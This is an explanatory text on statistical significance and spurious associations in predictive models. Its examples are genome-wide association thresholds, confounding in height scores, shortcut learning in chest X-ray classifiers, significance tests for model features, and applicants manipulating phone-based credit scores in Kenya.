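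A genome-wide association study tests common variants across the whole genome, whether or not a theory links them to the trait. For each variant, the researcher regresses the trait on the number of copies each person carries, adjusting for factors such as age and sex, and calculates a p-value.

The usual threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.00000005. It is a Bonferroni correction for about a million tests, which *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas. Studies often test several million variants, but people tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so many of the tests nearly duplicate each other. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* counts the independent ones as follows, using an estimate for people of European descent:

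- The genome has about 3,000 million positions, or 6,000 stretches of 500,000.
- Testing every common variant in one stretch is equivalent to about 150 independent tests.
- 6,000 × 150 = 900,000, or roughly a million.
- 0.05/1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, checked the standard threshold by permutation. In this method, the analyst shuffles the trait among the participants so that no variant has a real relationship to it, then runs all the tests and records the smallest p-value. After many shuffles, the threshold is the value that the smallest p-value falls below in only 5% of them. Their threshold was 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the standard figure.

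The right threshold depends on what researchers test. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* (2026) analyzes data with very many rare variants and calculates a threshold of about 7 × 10⁻⁹, which corrects for the equivalent of seven million independent tests.

Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, examined how well the standard threshold had worked. An early height study of 133,653 people had found 157 regions of the genome that passed it, and all 157 held up in a later study of nearly 700,000. That wasn't an independent check, because the later study included the same people. They therefore also ran simulations in which they knew which variants had real effects:

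| p-value cut-off | Height, 133,653 people: real regions found | Share of findings that are false | HDL cholesterol, 19,840 people: real regions found | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 181 | 0.9% | 9.5 | 2.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 223 | 2.2% | 12 | 6.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 283 | 5.4% | 17 | 20% |

The strict cut-off lets through few false findings but also excludes many real ones. The later, larger height study found 1,100 regions, seven times as many as the early one. A looser cut-off would have done little harm in the larger study but considerably more in the smaller one.

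Geneticists had several advantages that a lender's reviewer lacks:

- They can count the tests. The genome is finite and nobody can add to it, whereas a lender can always invent another ratio or time window.
- The whole field uses roughly the same threshold, so researchers can't easily choose one that suits their results.
- Samples grew from hundreds of people to millions, which restored much of the power that the strict threshold takes away.
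- Researchers try to repeat their findings in separate samples.

The 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold accounts for the number of variants tested but not the number of traits, so a team that uses it to study 50 traits should expect two or three false positives.

Replication also needs large samples. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest variants from one genome-wide study of depression and tested them in separate data, where only three passed the significance threshold of 0.0031. The typical power of those tests was 14%, so the researchers would have expected between two and seven variants to pass even if all 16 were truly associated with depression.

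### Height and ancestry

Even a strict threshold doesn't remove confounding, in which a third factor produces the association. A common source in genetics is population stratification. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans partly because of their diet. Any variant that is more common in the north will then correlate with height across Europe, even if it doesn't affect height. A correlation of only 0.01 would typically pass the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold in a study of about 300,000 people.

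Researchers try to prevent this by adjusting for principal components, a few numbers per person that summarize ancestry. A prominent finding about height showed that this adjustment is not always enough.

The finding relied on polygenic scores, which combine many variants into one prediction:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₖgₖ

Here g is the number of copies of a variant a person has, and β is the variant's estimated effect per copy. If three variants have effects of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 cm per copy, someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5 cm.

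From 2012 on, several groups reported that average height scores rose from southern to northern Europe by more than random drift could explain. They concluded that natural selection had favored tallness in the north. Most took their effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies with 253,288 participants.

Two teams repeated the work with the UK Biobank, a research database whose participants have much more similar ancestry. In *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) measured how much average scores differed among 19 European populations. Without selection or bias, their statistic should be about 18.

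| Source of the effect estimates | Variants with p < 0.01 | Variants with p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 1,100 (p = 10⁻²²⁰) | 48 (p = 0.0002) |
| UK Biobank | 64 (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷) | 33 (p = 0.02) |
| UK Biobank, siblings only | not significant | not significant |

The strict threshold removed most of the apparent difference, and comparing siblings removed the rest. Siblings have the same ancestry, so a variant that is merely more common in the north can't explain why one sibling is taller than another. The sibling estimates come from fewer people, so they are less precise and could also miss a small real difference.

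An earlier sibling study had seemed to confirm the north-south pattern. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found signs of stratification in that study's published estimates, although comparing siblings should have ruled it out. The sibling study's researchers then discovered a software bug, and the corrected estimates showed no clear pattern. Berg and colleagues also tried different cut-offs for including variants in the GIANT scores, but none eliminated the disagreement with the UK Biobank.

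Neither team doubted most of the individual variants that GIANT had found. The bias in each estimate was small, but it was in the same direction for thousands of variants, so it accumulated when researchers added the estimates up. The lender's rule could have the same problem if many of its 40 features partly reflect where people live. Each feature could have a sound p-value while the total score overstates the difference between two towns.

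The question of selection remains open. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) uses a different test, based on recent changes in the frequency of genetic variants, and still finds some evidence of selection for height. The correlation is about half as large in the sibling data as in the ordinary data.

### Strict and lenient scores

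To build a simple polygenic score, researchers pick the strongest variant in each group of correlated neighbors and drop those with p-values above a cut-off. A more lenient cut-off than 5 × 10⁻⁸ often predicts better because it includes many real variants whose effects are too weak to pass the stricter one. It also includes noise variants, but these mostly have small estimated effects, and their errors partly cancel.

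The next table shows how much of the variation in height among people of European ancestry each score explains. The first two rows come from a 2014 GIANT paper by Andrew Wood and colleagues, the third from *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype*, and the last two from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022).

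| People in the study | Variants in the score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 253,288 | about 700, all significant | 16% |
| 253,288 | about 9,500, mostly not significant | 29% |
| 1.2 million | 3,198, all significant | 32% |
| 5.4 million | 12,111, all significant | 40% |
| 5.4 million | more than a million, significant or not | 45% |

Restricting the score to significant variants reduced its predictive power by almost half in the smallest study. The reduction was about a ninth in the largest study, because most of the variants that matter had become significant.

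Depression is harder to predict, even with millions of participants. The 697 associations in the 2025 study all pass 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the study's best scores use far more variants. These scores explain 5.8% of the variation in underlying risk among Europeans. A randomly chosen person with depression has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 62% of the time.

Scores are less accurate in people whose ancestry differs from that of the study participants. For height, Yengo and colleagues report that the significant variants explain 40% of the variation among Europeans but only 10–20% in other groups. Using all the variants raises the latter range to 14–24%. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* tested scores across ancestries with a cut-off of 0.05. The scores explained 3.9% of the variation in risk among Europeans and about 0.2% in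 the largest study of people with African ancestry, where the association was not significant.

The variants in a polygenic score often have no effect themselves but are correlated with nearby variants that do, and those correlations differ between populations. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* (2026), a study of US Latinos, notes that accuracy depends on how closely a group's ancestry matches that of the people used to build the score.

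Lenient scores therefore tend to predict better within a population, but they can also exaggerate differences between populations, as the GIANT scores did. A lender that judged its model only by overall accuracy could miss the same kind of exaggeration.

### When a good model is mostly noise

Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, prove that accurate prediction sometimes requires a model made up mostly of irrelevant variables. They consider a simple setting with two equally common classes, such as borrowers who default and borrowers who repay, and N yes-or-no variables. Each of the K relevant variables either matches the class with probability 1/2 + γ or mismatches it with that probability. The others match it half the time. Within each class, all the variables are independent.

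The model is a majority vote. If n variables vote, of which k are relevant and point the right way, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most:

exp(−2γ²k²/n)

The number of relevant variables enters the calculation as a square, while irrelevant variables only add to n. With γ = 0.1, a vote of 50 relevant variables and no irrelevant ones is wrong about 8% of the time, compared with about 2% for a vote of 1,000 relevant variables and 9,000 irrelevant ones.

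In practice, the developer has to choose the variables from data. Helmbold and Long simulated 100,000 variables, of which 1,000 were relevant with γ = 0.1, and used only 100 training cases. A relevant variable matches about 60 of the 100 cases and an irrelevant one about 50, give or take five, so nobody can reliably tell them apart. The best models were more than 90% accurate and consisted overwhelmingly of irrelevant variables. Those with less than 25% irrelevant variables did far worse. Approximate calculations for the same set-up show how the result depends on the p-value cut-off:

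| p-value cut-off | Relevant variables | Irrelevant variables | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 (Bonferroni) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 25 | 8 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 240 | 660 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 460 | 3,500 | 93% |
| None | 1,000 | 99,000 | 74% |

The theorem covers any method that limits irrelevant variables, not just votes. Suppose that, on average, at least a share λ of the variables in a method's models are relevant. Suppose also that the numbers of relevant variables, total variables and training cases are:

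- K = (1/γ²) × exp(ln(1/γ)^(1/3))
- N = K × exp(ln(1/γ)^(1/4))
- m = 2 ln(32)/γ², or about 6.9/γ²

As γ shrinks toward zero, relevant variables become weaker and make up a smaller share of the total. The method's error rate is then at least λ/4, minus a term that goes to zero. For example, if at least 80% of the variables in a method's models are relevant, the method would be wrong at least 20% of the time in the limit. Under the same conditions, the error rate of a simple vote that includes nearly all the variables falls to zero.

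The proof relies on the fact that the better a variable matches the training cases, the more likely it is to be relevant. A developer who accepts only very good matches gets too few relevant variables for an accurate model, while accepting weaker matches lets in more irrelevant variables than relevant ones. In this setting, no cutoff avoids both problems.

Real data rarely look like this. If thousands of irrelevant variables were copies of each other, they would all vote the same way and could outvote the relevant ones. Helmbold and Long show that a weaker form of the bound for votes still holds if each variable depends on only a few others, and that relevant variables can differ somewhat in strength. But the theorem doesn't apply to a problem in which a few strong variables provide most of the predictive power, as past missed payments might in lending.

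It also doesn't mean that more variables are always better. In the lender's pool of 50 real variables and 4,950 noise variables, the quantity k²/n, which determines the bound, works out as follows:

| Variables in the vote | Real | Noise | k²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.7 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 20% | 14 | 3.4 | 11 |
| The 40 smallest p-values | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Everything with p < 0.05 | 40 | 248 | 5.6 |
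| All 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 0.5 |

Of these options, the lender's original list of 40 variables gives the most accurate vote, although 17 of them are noise. If a regulator required each variable to pass a Bonferroni correction, the list would contain much less noise, but the rule would be less accurate.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the purpose of the requirement. If the regulator mainly wants fewer wrong decisions, it can test the whole rule on fresh loans and tolerate some irrelevant variables. If it wants every applicant to be judged on variables that relate to default, it needs evidence about each variable, which the rule's accuracy can't provide. Helmbold and Long point out that their result contradicts the common view that accurate predictions validate the variables used to make them.

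### The knockoff filter

Testing one variable at a time also causes problems when variables are correlated. Suppose income affects default and rent does not, but people with higher incomes pay higher rents. Both variables will pass a significance test. A reviewer may want to know whether rent helps predict default once the other variables are taken into account.

Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method for this in 2015, called the knockoff filter. It controls the false discovery rate by giving every variable a fake competitor:

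1. For each variable, the analyst generates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other variables as the original does. The analyst does this without using the outcome. Swapping any variable with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
2. The analyst fits a model, such as the lasso, to the originals and knockoffs together, and measures the importance of each.
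3. For each pair, the analyst calculates W, the importance of the original minus that of the knockoff. If the original adds nothing to the other variables, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. For a cut-off t, the number of pairs with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many useless variables have W at or above t. The estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t).
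5. The analyst picks the smallest t for which this share is no more than the chosen rate q, and keeps the variables with W at or above t.

Suppose q is 10%. At one cut-off, 90 variables have a large enough positive W and 14 have an equally large negative W, so the estimate is 15/90 = 17%, which is too high. At a higher cut-off, the counts are 60 and 5, so the estimate is 6/60 = 10% and the analyst keeps the 60 variables.

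Shuffling each column would not produce valid knockoffs. A shuffled copy of rent would lose its correlation with income, so the real rent variable could score higher than the copy even if rent added no information beyond income.

The original filter assumes a linear regression with normally distributed errors and needs at least twice as many records as variables. A later version, called model-X, works with almost any relationship between the variables and the outcome, and with almost any model, including complicated machine learning. But the analyst must know the joint distribution of the variables. Geneticists have good models of how neighboring variants vary together. A lender would have to estimate the distribution for thousands of variables, though it could use the many applications it usually has with unknown outcomes. If the estimate is poor, the guarantee may fail.

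With q = 10%, the filter has to select at least ten variables or none, because even with no negative values the estimate is one divided by the number selected. Like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, it guarantees nothing about any particular variable. It also adjusts only for variables in the data. If ancestry affects height through diet and the analyst has measured neither, a variant that is only correlated with ancestry can still score higher than its knockoff.

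The knockoffs are partly random, so two runs on the same data can select different variables. A developer could repeat the procedure until a favorite variable passes. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the random seed after the developer has fixed the data and the model.

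## Chest X-ray models: real associations that do not carry over

Larger samples exposed the chance findings in genetics, but they can't expose an association that is real in the data and holds nowhere else, like the lender's link between default and the postcode of a closed factory. Medical imaging has many well-documented cases. A neural network learns to detect a disease from a few hospitals' X-rays and does well on held-out images from those hospitals, but it does much worse elsewhere because it relied on something other than the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

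### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

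The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without pneumonia. Guessing gives 0.5. No network was tested on images it had trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
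| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The higher figure was misleading even for the two training hospitals, because the same network's AUC was only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. AUC is calculated by comparing each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't. In the combined test set, roughly 73% of these comparisons pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, so recognizing the hospital is usually enough to get them right. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861.

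The difference is large for a screening test. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the combined test set and 77% of those in Indiana.

A network trained to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but covering it would have done little to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

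The problem can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Zech and colleagues then tested whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the shortcut. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

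| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely pneumonia was tied to which hospital an X-ray came from, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

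### A scanner mark at two hospitals

An example shows why a significance test can't catch this. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 10,000 X-rays, and a disease affects 10% of the patients at A and 2% at B. One make of scanner leaves a small mark on every image it takes. Hospital A uses that scanner for 90% of its X-rays and hospital B for 10%, whether or not the patient is ill.

| | Ill, among images with the mark | Ill, among images without it |
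|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Hospital B | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| Both together | 920 of 10,000 (9.2%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |

Within each hospital, the mark is unrelated to the disease, but in the pooled data, patients whose images have the mark are 3.3 times as likely to be ill. The p-value is about 0.00002 with 1,000 images in these proportions, about 2 × 10⁻²¹ with 5,000, and about 6 × 10⁻⁸¹ with all 20,000. The mark would pass even the geneticists' threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ with fewer than 2,000 images.

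The extra images make the p-value smaller but leave the pooled rates at 9.2% and 2.8%, so a rule based on those rates is just as wrong at a new hospital. If 2% of hospital C's patients have the disease and all of its images have the mark, the rule will estimate each patient's risk at 9.2%, more than four times too high. Testing the rule on held-out images from A and B would not reveal this error, because those images contain the same association.

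At A and B, the mark suggests which hospital the patient is in. But a doctor at A already knows that, and needs help telling A's patients apart.

Comparing patients within each hospital exposes the problem, much as comparing siblings exposed confounding by ancestry in the height studies. But the reviewer has to suspect that the hospital matters and know which hospital each image came from. The comparison would also be impossible if every image from A had the mark and none from B did, because neither hospital would have both marked and unmarked images.

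### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, developers trained COVID-19 detectors on data with almost exactly that flaw. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so developers took positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical data set of this kind, combining 408 COVID-19 images from scientific articles and websites with 112,120 older images from NIH. They built a second data set in which the positive and negative cases both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

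DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either data set had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same data set, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other, so about half of their advantage over guessing disappeared. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" did not explain it.

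The researchers edited images to find out what the networks were using. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the new marker raised the predicted probability of the disease from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the p-value of 0.005 implies that only four of them raised the probability more than the marker did. The null hypothesis is that the marker affects the network's prediction no more than any other patch does, so the test is about the network rather than the disease.

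The networks could also learn real signs of COVID-19 in the lungs. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts, because networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both data sets, a network that only recognized men would do better than chance on both.

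The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave said that clinical use of these detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had laboratory tests for the virus (Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, 2021).

### Shortcuts in newer models

Researchers still find shortcuts in current imaging models. Known cues include scanner type, skin markings and the patient's age, sex or race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also use cues too subtle for people to see.

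One visible cue is a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an older network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without them. Several newer models, trained on images paired with text, showed similar results. These models therefore do worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A test at another hospital might miss the problem, because doctors there use drains too.

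Another cause is that diseases tend to occur together. Developers usually train one network to report many findings, and the network may infer one finding from another that often accompanies it. *RoentMod* (2025) altered real X-rays to check for this and concluded that leading diagnostic models may take this shortcut.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can also rely on the text instead of the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on standard benchmarks overstates how much these models use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports the same weakness for chest X-rays. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) finds that models could give the same answer after researchers had removed the evidence for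 it.

These studies don't give a single figure for how often current models rely on shortcuts, and it is easy to overestimate. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 models for tissue slides on samples from 34 medical centers. Several models grouped the samples more by center than by biology. The review cautions that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. Showing that the model uses it requires changing that information and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

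### Why "each feature must be significant" doesn't fit pixels

The networks in Zech and colleagues' study took images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 inputs. A regulator could in principle demand a p-value for each pixel, but a pixel has no fixed meaning, since it may show a rib in one patient, lung in another and a metal token in a third. Neighboring pixels also carry nearly the same information, so changing just one rarely affects the prediction, even in the middle of a tumor.

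Testing the network's 6,963,081 internal weights is no better, because none corresponds to a variable that a reviewer could name. Like the tree-based models in insurance filings, such a network provides no ordinary p-values.

### AICO: masking a feature

Some newer tests treat the model as a black box. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, hide a feature and measure whether the finished model's predictions get worse. For each case i in a test set, the analyst calculates:

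Δᵢ = score with the feature's real value − score with the feature masked

The score measures how well the prediction matches the outcome. To mask a feature, the analyst replaces it with a neutral value, such as its average in the training data. The null hypothesis is that the median of Δ is zero or less, meaning that the feature's real value does not improve the typical prediction.

A sign test then counts the cases in which Δ is positive. If the true median is exactly zero, each case is like a coin toss. With 100 test cases and a 0.05 threshold, a feature is significant if 59 or more predictions improve. If exactly 58 improve, the feature is randomly labeled significant about a quarter of the time, which makes the test's false-positive rate exactly 5%.

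The researchers tested AICO on simulated data with 12 real variables and seven noise variables. With a numerical outcome and 500,000 test cases, it found all 12 real variables and no noise variables in each of ten runs. With a yes-or-no outcome, it found every real variable, but noise variables passed in 4 of 70 tests, even at a threshold of 0.01. Another method, which retrains the model without each feature, passed noise variables in 33 of the 70 tests and took more than a thousand times as long. AICO needs a lot of data. With 1,000 test cases and a yes-or-no outcome, it missed one of the weaker real variables in every run.

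Giesecke and colleagues also applied AICO to a model that predicts default among 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. Nine of the 23 variables were significant at the 0.01 level: six months of repayment history, marital status, sex and age. The p-value for sex was about 10⁻³⁷. The amounts customers had paid were not significant. A rule requiring each variable to be significant would have accepted sex and rejected payment amounts, although US fair lending law prohibits discrimination based on sex, age or marital status.

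So a significant result shows that the model uses a feature and that this improves most of its predictions on data like the test set, but not that the model *should* use it. Suppose a model for hospitals A and B relied only on the scanner mark, predicting a 9.2% risk with it and 2.8% without it. In a test set of 20,000 images with the same proportions, masking the mark by switching it on or off would show that its real value improved 10,640 predictions (53%). The p-value would be about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, so the mark would easily pass the significance test.

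A statistically insignificant result is also ambiguous. The test ignores the size of each change, so it can miss a feature that matters a great deal in a minority of cases.

AICO's experiments all used tables of named variables. To apply the test to an X-ray, someone would have to decide which region to mask and what to put there. A black rectangle might change the prediction simply because the training images contained none.

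### UNMASK: significance tests for finding shortcuts

Significance tests are more useful for finding suspicious features than for approving them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses them to find such features in models that classify text. In its main experiment, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Such models can learn, for instance, that words like "never" usually mean a contradiction.

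The method has three main steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. It proposed 625, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
2. The researchers split 5,000 labeled examples into a discovery half and a validation half (the split need not be equal). They tested each pattern against each of the three labels, 516 tests in all, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate. A pattern also needed a strong enough association, and it had to pass again on the validation data. They kept the ten best patterns.
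3. A language model rewrote sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier's probability for the suspect label fell significantly, the researchers concluded that the classifier had been using the pattern.

Of the ten patterns, the classifier BERT used nine and another, RoBERTa, used six. Neither used the pattern with the strongest association in the data, an odds ratio of 10, which combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. Statistical association was thus a poor guide to what a model had learned, even with a correction for multiple tests and a second sample.

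The third step also checks the second. In movie reviews, words like "stupid" and "superb" passed the statistical tests, as expected, because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. Rewriting reviews to remove these words but keep the opinion did not significantly change the predictions.

A false positive does less harm in this role. A noise pattern that passes the second step wastes some of the researchers' time on rewriting, whereas a noise variable that passes a regulator's threshold goes into the decision rule. Missed shortcuts are the greater danger. UNMASK can find only patterns that someone can write as code, so it misses shortcuts such as a writer's style. The rewriting also introduces errors. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct answer. Removing one pattern may also change other things about a sentence.

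For X-rays, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a similar search. Each "detective" is a network that detects one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If it separates COVID-19 images from the others better than chance, the data set contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public data set, but not in three data sets that medical professionals assembled.

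### New sites and changed inputs

The most direct test for a local association is to run the finished model at another site, as Zech and colleagues did in Indiana, but that site needs enough patients with the disease. The score of the network trained only on NIH images fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.725 in Indiana, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.58). But Indiana had only 39 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its score ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with a drop of about 0.1 or with no drop. A regulator should ask for the interval and not accept "no significant difference" as proof that a model carries over.

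A model's performance can also drop at a new site for reasons other than shortcuts, such as milder cases or different labeling. And good results there don't rule out shortcuts that exist at every site, such as chest drains.

Deliberately changing the inputs can catch associations that do not carry over. A model's diagnosis should change when a lesion is erased but not when a left-right marker is swapped. This test requires someone to think of the cue and to edit the image without adding a new one. The random patches in the COVID-19 study were a useful control because they helped check whether the editing itself affected the result.

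A lender can run both tests more easily than a hospital can. It can score loans from another state or from later years, and it can change only the postcode on an application and see how much the predicted risk moves. In the factory town, the first test would show the rule's accuracy falling, and the second would show that much of the score depended on the postcode.

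## Credit scores from phone data: applicants who change their behaviour

An applicant who knows the scoring rule can change an entry on an application to get a loan, just as a lender can change one to see how it affects the score. A feature could pass a corrected significance threshold and predict repayment on later loans and in another state, then lose much of its value because applicants learned that the lender used it.

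Credit scores based on phone records are especially easy to manipulate. In Kenya and other developing countries, lenders offer small "digital credit" loans through smartphone apps. The app records how an applicant uses the phone, and a model turns those records into a credit score. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding, according to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). Phone use can predict repayment because it reflects how people live. Someone with a steady job may make more calls, for instance. But applicants without a steady job can also make more calls, and texts cost almost nothing, while a long record of repaid loans takes years to build. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a scam artist had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out the rule, and taken $30,000 in a single day.

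### What it costs to change a feature

Björkegren and colleagues use a simple model of how applicants respond. Suppose each unit of a feature x is worth β to the applicant, because that is its weight in the score. Without any incentive, the applicant's behavior would be x₀. Moving away from it costs ½c(x − x₀)², so small changes are cheap and large ones get steadily more expensive. The applicant chooses x to maximize:

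βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

One more unit brings a benefit of β and an extra cost of c(x − x₀). The applicant stops where the two are equal, which gives:

x = x₀ + β/c

If everyone has the same cost c, everyone changes their behaviour by the same amount. With β = 2 and c = 1, applicants who would naturally make 10 and 12 calls a week make 12 and 14 instead. The ranking and the feature's correlation with repayment stay the same, so the lender only has to move its cut-off. But if c is 0.5 for the first applicant and 2 for the second, they make 14 and 13 calls, and the ranking reverses.

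When some applicants find it harder than others to change their behaviour, the differences add noise to the feature x. Suppose x₀ has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, while β/c has a variance of 3 and is unrelated to both x₀ and repayment. The variance of x is then 1 + 3 = 4, so its standard deviation doubles. Its covariance with repayment doesn't change, because the added β/c is unrelated to repayment. The correlation therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the share of variation in repayment that the feature accounts for falls from 16% to 4%.

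With 10,000 borrowers, a correlation of 0.2 still has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁰. A reviewer who retested the feature would pass it again, even at the geneticists' threshold. Comparing the old and new correlations would reveal the drop, since each has a standard error of only about 0.01.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the model on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi with the Busara Center, a local research organization. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and which apps they opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app instead paid small weekly rewards, similar in size to a typical digital loan.

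The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones. These weeks showed their natural behavior, x₀.
- In simple weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These weeks showed how costly each behavior was to change.
- In complex weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, say, that the participant had a high income. Some participants knew only the target. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what they would earn.

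Participants responded to the simple rewards. The number of texts they sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Rewarding one behavior could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

The next table gives some of the estimated costs. The last column shows how far the model predicts a typical participant would change their behaviour for a payment of one cent per unit.

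| Behavior | Estimated cost, c | Predicted weekly change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th, so the noise in the model reflected real differences between people. People who described themselves as good with technology had a 9% advantage on average.

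The researchers then built two rules for each target. The standard one was a lasso fitted to natural behavior. The manipulation-aware one picked the weights that would work best after people had responded. In the notation above, where y is the correct payment and α a constant, it minimizes the average of:

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

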